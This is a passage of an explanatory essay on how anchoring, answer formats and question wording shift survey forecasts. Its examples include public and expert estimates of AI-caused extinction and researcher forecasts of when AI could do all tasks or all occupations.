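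Frederick and Mochon proposed instead that an anchor distorts the response scale. After thinking about a 20-pound dog, a person may feel that 1,000 pounds is an enormous weight and give a giraffe a lower number, without imagining a smaller giraffe. If so, anchoring should weaken or disappear when people answer in another form. In two of Röseler and colleagues' studies, participants marked a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number, and anchoring was weak or absent. This fits scale distortion, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the response scale may not be the reason.

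People may also treat an anchor as information, assuming that nobody would ask about 2,000 miles if the answer were nowhere near it. If so, they should be less influenced by numbers that provide little information about the answer, and the metastudy did find weaker effects for such anchors. An experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999) fits this account less well. They used participants' social security numbers as anchors and asked afterwards whether the numbers had been informative. About a third said yes, but the correlation between anchor and estimate was a quarter as strong among them as among the rest.

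These explanations are compatible, and there may be others. For example, *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. None of the experiments above shows that one mechanism explains every kind of anchoring.

### Which anchoring effects replicate?

People's tendency to anchor on a number they are asked to consider is among the most reliable findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 groups of participants, 25 of them in the United States. The effect was statistically significant for every question in every group. The table shows the average answers and the indices calculated from them. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the high-anchor and low-anchor averages.

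| Question | Anchors | Mean answers | Index | Standardised difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

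Klein and colleagues told participants that the true value was above the low anchor or below the high one. The anchors therefore gave participants real, if unhelpful, information, so some of the movement toward them may have been reasonable.

A much broader review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. But the results varied enormously, and the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured a different kind of quantity, or when people merely came across it.

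The evidence on random anchors is particularly confusing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits were then willing to pay much more. A replication in Sweden found a similar effect. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found no effect when they rolled dice in front of 79 students to set the anchor, and another team that used dice in 2020 found none either. Both dice experiments asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not explain the difference. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

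Anchoring has replicated worst for numbers that people only happen to see. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that even the number in a phone's model name could affect forecasts of its sales. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated that experiment with a far larger sample and found practically no effect. The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) comes to the same conclusion about this type of anchoring in general. People who design questionnaires should worry about any figure in the question itself, but probably not about the page numbers.

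### Estate agents, judges and economic forecasters

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested whether professionals resist anchors in their own field. Estate agents visited a house for sale and received a detailed booklet about it, including an asking price that the researchers varied. Agents who saw a higher asking price valued the house more highly. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives an anchoring index of 41% for the agents and 48% for business students without experience in property, so expertise reduced the effect by about a seventh. The agents denied that the asking price had influenced them, while the students admitted it.

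An asking price is usually some evidence of a house's value, so the agents were not necessarily foolish to use it. The lawyers in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), by contrast, had an anchor with no bearing on the right sentence. They read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, an anchoring index of about 0.42. Across the paper's experiments, legal expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

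The dice result does not deserve much weight, because the sample was small and later economics experiments with dice found no effect. The wider finding does not depend on it. A meta-analysis of legal experiments, which Palo Alto University summarises in *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, concludes that anchoring occurs in legal decisions, though its strength seems to vary with the situation.

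Economic forecasters are a closer comparison for people who forecast AI, since they predict numbers for a living and soon learn the outcome. Campbell and Sharpe's *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices* (2009) examines professional forecasts of monthly US economic statistics. The consensus leaned towards the values of recent months. Suppose that the evidence supports a forecast E and the recent value is A, but forecasters give A a weight w that it doesn't deserve. They will then report

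F = (1 − w)E + wA,

and the outcome will on average differ from their forecast by

E − F = [w/(1 − w)] × (F − A).

If last month's figure was 100, the evidence points to 150 and w, the weight on last month's figure, is 0.2, forecasters will predict 140. The outcome will on average be 10 higher than their forecast, a quarter of the 40 points they had already moved from last month's figure. Campbell and Sharpe found errors of this form. Bond yields responded only to the part of the error that could not be predicted from this pattern, which suggests that traders had already allowed for the bias.

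This doesn't prove that individual forecasters were biased. If each has different, imperfect evidence, each should stay fairly close to last month's figure. Averaging their forecasts cancels much of the error in their evidence but doesn't remove their caution, so a consensus can stay too close to recent values even when every forecaster has reasoned well.

Knowing about the particular quantity probably protects people more than professional status does. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring. The results in the table above fit this too, since Americans are more likely to know roughly how far New York is from San Francisco than how many babies are born each day. The evidence is not conclusive, though. An early version of the fifty-year review, *50 Years of Anchoring*, lists knowledge among the things that reduce the effect, but the published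 version's abstract does not. Familiarity alone may not be enough either, since *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's. An AI researcher may know a great deal about current models, but nobody knows nearly as much about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

Survey organisers also can't easily pick out the people who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchored questions. A person's susceptibility on one question was only weakly related to their susceptibility on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. Researchers usually want at least 0.3 for a reliable measure.

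### When is a starting point useful?

Good forecasters often start from a number on purpose. If 5% of similar projects have failed, it is sensible to start with a 5% chance of failure for the next one and to stay close to that without good evidence for moving. A base rate like this can influence an estimate as strongly as a number from a wheel of fortune does.

One way to tell a useful starting point from a harmful anchor is to ask whether the number would probably have been different if the truth were different. The failure rate of past projects would have been higher if such projects were riskier, but the wheel would have stopped at 65 no matter how many African countries were in the United Nations. Adjusting an estimate towards the wheel's number is an error, even if it happens to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

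A person can give the number too much weight even when it is informative. Campbell and Sharpe's calculation can detect this when applied to an individual's past forecasts. Suppose a forecaster starts from a base rate of 5% and raises it to 8% for a large group of projects that look risky. If 8% of them fail, the adjustment was the right size. If 12% fail, the forecaster adjusted too little, and if 6% fail, too much.

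Researchers can't run this check on forecasts of events in 2100, so they have to rely on splitting respondents randomly into two halves and showing each half a different number. If the numbers are arbitrary, any difference beyond chance between the two halves' forecasts is harmful anchoring. If the numbers are real base rates, a difference is desirable, but the experiment can't show whether respondents moved by the right amount.

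## How much does the answer format change estimates of AI catastrophe?

One of the largest recorded shifts in estimates of AI risk occurred when researchers questioned the same people twice in different response formats (the form an answer must take, such as a percentage, "1 in X", a slider or a choice of ranges). The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public with participants in its 2022 tournament, the XPT. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the medians of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

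The institute then questioned the group again, giving them ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. This time respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", ten examples | Ratio |
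| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. The two AI estimates differ by 13.3 in log-odds, about two and a half times the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the institute's adversarial collaboration.

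The relative size of the two estimates changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians may not match any one person's view, but this suggests that the format affects people's numbers more than their sense of which risk is larger.

The survey also asked for the year in which humanity will go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% chance of extinction by 2500 implies about an 11% chance by 2100. With a 5% chance by 2100, the risk would reach 50% around the year 3100, and with a 1 in 15 million chance, it would take about 800 million years. The dates therefore fit the percentages far better than they fit the "1 in X" answers. This supports the percentages only weakly, because people may expect most of the danger to come after 2100, and 2500 may be a rounded guess.

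### Do percentages raise estimates, or do tiny examples lower them?

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show which of them moved the answers.

The percentages may have been too high, because most percentages people meet in daily life, such as a party's chance of winning an election, are well above 1% and well below 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 2% because it is a small number. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

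Research on how people read risks suggests an effect in the same direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less likely or risky than "1 in 20 people". They would then need to give a higher number as a percentage than as a frequency to express the same worry. But this difference seems far too small to produce a factor of 750,000. People can also give tiny percentages. In the same public survey, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

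Alternatively, the examples may have lowered the answers. Both "1 in X" medians were within a factor of three of the chance of a newborn becoming president. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers show where they rank AI extinction among the examples but not what probability they give it.

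The lightning figure would be the same whether AI was harmless or deadly, so it isn't evidence about AI. It could still help people who don't know how small 1 in 300,000 is. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly the right answer. This is only one guess, but it shows that an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate.

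An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question. The table shows what the median estimates for AI-caused extinction would be if only the format mattered, or if only the examples did.

| Version of the question | If only the format matters | If only the examples matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage, no examples | 2% | 2% |
| Percentage, tiny examples | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
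| "1 in X", no examples | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
| "1 in X", tiny examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

The institute's survey covered only the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same answers. Real results would probably fall in between, and the examples might have more effect in one format than the other. Each person should also answer only once, because the institute's respondents had already given a percentage when they saw the second question, and some may have taken it as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

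A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's announcement of its XPT report, proposed a simpler test with two groups. One would see examples of very small probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see examples written as "1 in X", with none lower than 1 in 100, the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the first group gave lower estimates, the examples would matter more than the format.

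### Do risk ladders make people more accurate?

Psychologists have run similar experiments on more familiar hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of hazards on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The researchers tested whether it helped to show people a risk ladder, a list of comparison risks with their probabilities.

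The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparison risks did not weaken this effect. Separately, the comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more likely hazards relatively little. The answer format and the comparison risks may therefore both have contributed to the XPT result, although these studies can't show how much each contributed.

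The ladders lowered people's estimates of rare hazards, which was an improvement because those estimates had been far too high on average. But the researchers found no evidence that comparison risks made a person's estimates agree better with the same person's risk ratings on other scales. Dividing everyone's estimates for rare hazards by 1,000 might also bring the average closer to the truth, but the estimates would be no better at showing which rare hazard people thought more likely.

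The finding is hard to apply to AI. The researchers could call the lower answers more accurate because they knew how often the hazards occur, but nobody knows whether 2% is too high for extinction caused by AI. A list of comparison risks might correct a gross overestimate or turn a reasonable estimate into a gross underestimate.

Researchers can at least test which formats work best for rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In the interview, which Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. In the first few hundred responses, some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger warned this result might not hold up.

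### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters should be more fluent in probability.

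This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format and examples lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 1,000, rather than the factor of 600,000 seen with the public, their median for AI-caused extinction would fall from 3% to 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question with experts or superforecasters, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

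Superforecasters are willing to give very small percentages. Hadshar gives their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 as 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. People who distinguish 0.0001% from 0.38% are not just writing the smallest number that comes to mind, but they might still give different answers if asked for "1 in X".

Experience in another field suggests that experts can struggle with answer formats. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking cancer specialists to mark several probabilities on a single line with only 0, 0.5 and 1 labelled. The specialists seemed to space their marks partly to look neat. They were also asked how many patients out of 100 with certain characteristics would show some further feature, but they found it very hard or impossible to picture 100 such patients because oesophageal cancer is rare in the Netherlands. These were observations rather than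 a controlled comparison, but they suggest that AI experts probably wouldn't find it natural to picture 30 million worlds, one of which AI destroys.

### Did the briefing anchor the XPT's experts?

The XPT's background material on AI extinction showed participants seven earlier estimates: 5% four times, 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Some readers of the results suspect that the AI experts' median was 3% because the experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%. On this view, the superforecasters gave lower estimates because they were better at resisting the anchor, or because they noticed that most of the figures came from the same intellectual community.

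Hadshar sets the XPT results beside several well-known estimates, including 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, 5% from Joseph Carlsmith, 5% from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 1.9% from Metaculus. These estimates don't all refer to the same event. Ord and Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disasters that some people survive. Anyone who treated their figures as estimates of extinction would start from too high a number, even without any anchoring.

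The briefing may well have influenced people, but it is a weak explanation for the gap between the groups because both had the same material. In their first, private forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100, the median AI expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 0.5%. A shared anchor can produce such a gap only if one group is much more susceptible to it, and experiments on anchoring give little reason to expect so large a difference. Most of the 29 AI experts' final estimates were also spread between about 0.1% and near certainty, so the 5% figure can't have anchored them very strongly.

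It isn't clear that the briefing would have raised the experts' estimates. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought that many others had treated the estimates of Ord and Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable view and had not wanted to go higher. If so, the briefing lowered the highest forecasts and may also have raised the lowest ones.

Some participants relied openly on the earlier estimates. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. The expert was deferring to Ord, which can be reasonable if Ord knows more. To measure any anchoring beyond such deference, the institute would have needed to give a random half of the participants a briefing without the numbers.

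Who took part probably explains more of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to join a tournament about them. This would raise the experts' median even if the briefing changed nobody's mind. But it doesn't show that the experts are wrong, since studying the subject may also make people worried.

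Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. Neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. This pattern could also arise without bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried others were, which is harder to explain without bias.

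The XPT asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as make their own. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts and the fifth who did so worst, and compares their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause.

| | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
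| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments probably gave lower estimates. This is possible, but there are other explanations. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes this will predict the group badly, while someone close to the median will do well without understanding anybody's arguments. Careless participants would also tend to predict others badly, and they may have given careless estimates of extinction too.

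The institute's later adversarial collaboration suggests that the two camps also disagree about timing. The sceptics' estimate for 2100 was far below the concerned group's, but Karger reports that the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics' low estimates for 2100 are therefore unlikely to come purely from a habit of giving tiny probabilities to any AI disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

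### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

Answer formats can affect estimates even when they all use percentages. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports on four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents said how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity go extinct or become "substantially disempowered" by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%, but people gave substantially lower answers with the buttons.

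AI Impacts suggests that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Respondents can also enter 0.5% in a text box, but they have to think of it themselves. But some of the difference in averages could come from how ranges were converted into numbers. For at least part of the analysis, AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into 11% rather than the midpoint of 15%.

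Each person estimated the risk before and after reading an argument, and people who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. AI Impacts points out that it is hard to select the same number twice on a slider. Some of these changes were therefore probably accidental.

The arguments had little effect in the main poll. About 65% of participants gave the same answer afterwards, 20% went up and 15% went down, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It included the claim that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", and a reader suggested in the comments that people had shifted towards this number. That would lower the estimate of anyone who started at the median of 11%. If the reader is right, the 5% figure lowered the public's estimates, although it supposedly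 raised those of the XPT experts.

AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll" and did no careful analysis or error checking. Some answers made little sense. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The poll is a reason to test buttons against text boxes in a larger experiment, but it doesn't provide a figure for correcting other surveys.

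### Changing the event in the question

The poll's median of 11% is more than five times the XPT public survey's 2%, but AI Impacts also included disempowerment, set no deadline and asked people to suppose that very advanced AI gets built. All three differences should raise the answer, so the gap can't be attributed to the response format or to bias.

It is harder to excuse some of the results from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. In 2022 it put these questions to the researchers:

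| Outcome | Median probability |
| --- | --- |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome | 10% |

The third outcome is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and the difference may be due to chance. Such a jump in the median is more likely when answers cluster at round numbers. Mentioning loss of control may also have made the outcome seem more likely by giving people a concrete story. In the next survey, AI Impacts added a version of the second question with a limit of 100 years. The median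 was again 5%, although a deadline should lower the probability if people think the outcome could also happen later.

The choice of event also changes how much experts and superforecasters seem to disagree. In the XPT, the experts' median for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was six times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' (20% versus 9%).

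Some pollsters offer phrases instead of numbers. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 66% of Americans said AI was "not at all likely" to cause human extinction within ten years, and 46% said the same for 50 years. Phrases suit respondents who have no number in mind, but "not at all likely" was the lowest option, so someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 1 in 30 million could both choose it.

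## How does question wording change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Forecasts of dates are also sensitive to wording. The best evidence is AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, in which two changes of wording make a large difference. Researchers give later dates when a question names a year and asks for a probability (fixed-years) than when it names a probability and asks for a year (fixed-probabilities). They also expect machines to be able to do every task several decades before they can take over every occupation, although the two events sound almost identical.

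### How thousands of answers become one date

The survey invites people who recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 in its title answered the fourth edition in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that edition, puts the response rate at 10%. It adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from.

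The 2023 edition is the best documented. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each respondent one of the two formats for the whole survey. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform people at every task). Half of the respondents to this question estimated how many years it would be until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

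Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. The analysts fill in the rest with a gamma distribution, whose cumulative probability after t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities approach 100%. For each respondent, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve.

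Suppose a researcher answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers in 2023. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits them well:

| Years from the survey | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's answer | 10% | | 50% | | 90% |
| Fitted curve | 10% | 24% | 50% | 81% | 88% |

The researcher never gave a probability for 10 or 40 years, but the curve supplies one for each. This makes it possible to combine the researcher's answers with those of someone who answered the fixed-years question.

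The analysts average everyone's probabilities for each year to get the group forecast. Suppose a second researcher gives 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. At 27 years, the first researcher's curve is at about 64% and the second's is at about 37%, so the average is about 50%. The group's 50% date is therefore 27 years away, whereas averaging the two researchers' own 50% dates would give 30 years.

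### Naming the year leads to later dates

The second researcher's answers were also the medians for their format. The median respondent asked for dates expected even odds in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities reached 50% only at 40 years. The fitted forecasts also differ twofold. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date that is 17 years away when based on fixed-probabilities answers and 34 years away when based on fixed-years answers. They weight the formats equally to get the published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

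The same thing happens with narrower questions. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, including forecasts of when machines could take over the work of a retail salesperson. The median fixed-years respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043. Among people who had to name the 50% date themselves, about 85% gave an earlier date.

AI Impacts (2017) found the same effect in the first survey of researchers. It also found the effect among non-specialists on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who answered questions during the survey's preparation. The 2022 edition found it again. Portfolio gives only combined dates for the 2024 answers, so it is unclear whether the gap between formats has persisted.

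Random assignment means that the gap must come from the question, but the reason is less clear. Respondents may be anchoring on the numbers in the question. Those who start with "within 10 years" may think of a low probability and then raise it too little for later years. Those who start with a 10% chance may think of a near date and then push it back too little for 50% and 90%. Both habits would produce the observed gap, but adjusting too little from a first answer can't explain why the first answers already differ. The median fixed-years respondent gives 10% for the first ten years, while the curve through the median fixed-probabilities answers gives 24%.

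Overconfidence doesn't explain the difference well either. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people who named values were more overconfident than people who judged the odds of given values. If overconfidence alone were at work here, the fixed-years answers would be more spread out, with higher probabilities for very early dates and lower ones for late dates. Instead, their median probabilities are lower at 10, 20 and 40 years, so the whole forecast is later.

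Another, simpler cause may be that a fixed-probabilities question makes everyone name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely, including people who doubt that it will ever happen. A few of them evidently wrote something like a million years, but others may settle for a large number that looks sensible. A fixed-years question lets them write a low probability such as 5%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation against anchoring, which a survey could do by varying the years it shows or by adding a box for "never".

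Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The choice of format therefore can't account for the change between those editions. Whichever format is better, the survey is evidence that researchers' expectations moved earlier. It is weaker evidence for any particular arrival year.

### Would better forecasters settle which format to use?

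Zhu and colleagues compared the formats in an experiment with 1,147 people. The fixed-probabilities format confused some respondents, but it identified the good forecasters more reliably, which is a reason to use it for finding out whose judgment to trust.

A question format that ranks forecasters consistently doesn't necessarily produce more accurate dates, because the forecasters may share a bias. Suppose three people forecast an event that will happen in 2040. Under one format they answer 2035, 2032 and 2028, and under another they answer 2041, 2038 and 2042. The first format spreads the forecasters out and may rank them the same way every time, but its dates are all at least five years too early, while the second format's dates are all within two years of the event.

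A confusing question format might even be better for ranking forecasters. If poor forecasters are more likely to misread the question, their confused answers will set them apart from good ones. But those same answers would make a survey's average less accurate. It remains unclear which format gives more accurate dates for advanced AI, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know.

### All tasks or all occupations?

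The other wording effect is larger. Some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", which the survey defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as worded to be logically equivalent, but the answers have been far apart in every edition of the survey. The table shows the number of years from the survey to each date in brackets, and the last column divides the number of years for occupations by the number for tasks.

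| Edition | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 (45) | about 2136 (120) | about 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations exceeded 60 years in the first three editions and has now fallen to 56. But both dates have also moved closer to the present, and researchers still expect occupations to take about four times as long as tasks. Relative to the expected wait, the two answers are therefore at least as far apart as before.

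Anchoring on the numbers shown can't explain much of the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In the fixed-probabilities format, both questions show the same three percentages, yet in 2023 the median date given for a 50% chance was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

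Earlier questions may matter more than the wording. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could replace. Many named jobs in computing and mathematics, science or healthcare. Thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give a later date for all occupations than they otherwise would have.

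This could distort the forecasts or improve them. "Every task" includes the hardest task, but people who read it quickly may imagine machines that do most things well. As the marble experiments showed, people tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all go right. If that happens here, thinking of difficult occupations would correct the error, and the later date would be the more considered one. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because nobody who answered the tasks question had to name the hardest task first.

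Only the tasks question also tells respondents to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Somebody who expects a war or a collapse in research could therefore consistently give a later date for occupations. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 2023 forecasts gave tasks a 50% chance by 2047 and occupations only a 20% chance by about 2051. To explain that difference, researchers would have to expect disruption to prevent automation, or delay it past 2051, in at least 60% of the futures where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

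Some respondents probably thought the questions were about different things. Grace and colleagues suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may assume occupations include physical work but tasks don't. Respondents may also estimate when companies will actually replace their workers, even though both questions are explicitly about feasibility only. In either case, the later date would be a sensible answer to a different question, and the gap would reflect misunderstanding rather than bias in people's expectations.

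These explanations could all be partly right, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the fourth edition still don't know why the gap is so large. An experiment could narrow down the causes fairly cheaply. One random group would get the occupations question without the preliminary jobs, another would get the tasks question after naming the hardest task, and both would get the same assumption about disruption.

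### The analyst's choices also move the date

Readers of the survey usually see one year, which someone has to choose. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) led with 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (later corrected to 2060). It described leaving out the answers to the occupations question as biased, because those forecasts had been much later in the 2016 survey.

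Other writers favor the tasks date too. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both the tasks and occupations dates. Sarma and colleagues also quote 2047 in their key findings on timelines, although they warn that framing substantially changes the results of such surveys.

Adamczewski proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. He also turns individual curves into a group forecast by taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The table shows the effect on the 2023 results. His figure for occupations under the published method is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.

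| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks only, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2110. The combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the separate ones because a mean of probabilities gives a lot of influence to people who think the event is centuries away. If seven out of ten people are certain that the event will have happened by 2100 and three are certain that it never will, then from 2100 on the mean stays at 70% while the median is 100%. Respondents are split in this way on occupations, with one large group giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near one.

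Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and uses it largely because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates. Averaging the dates would not give a useful estimate, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

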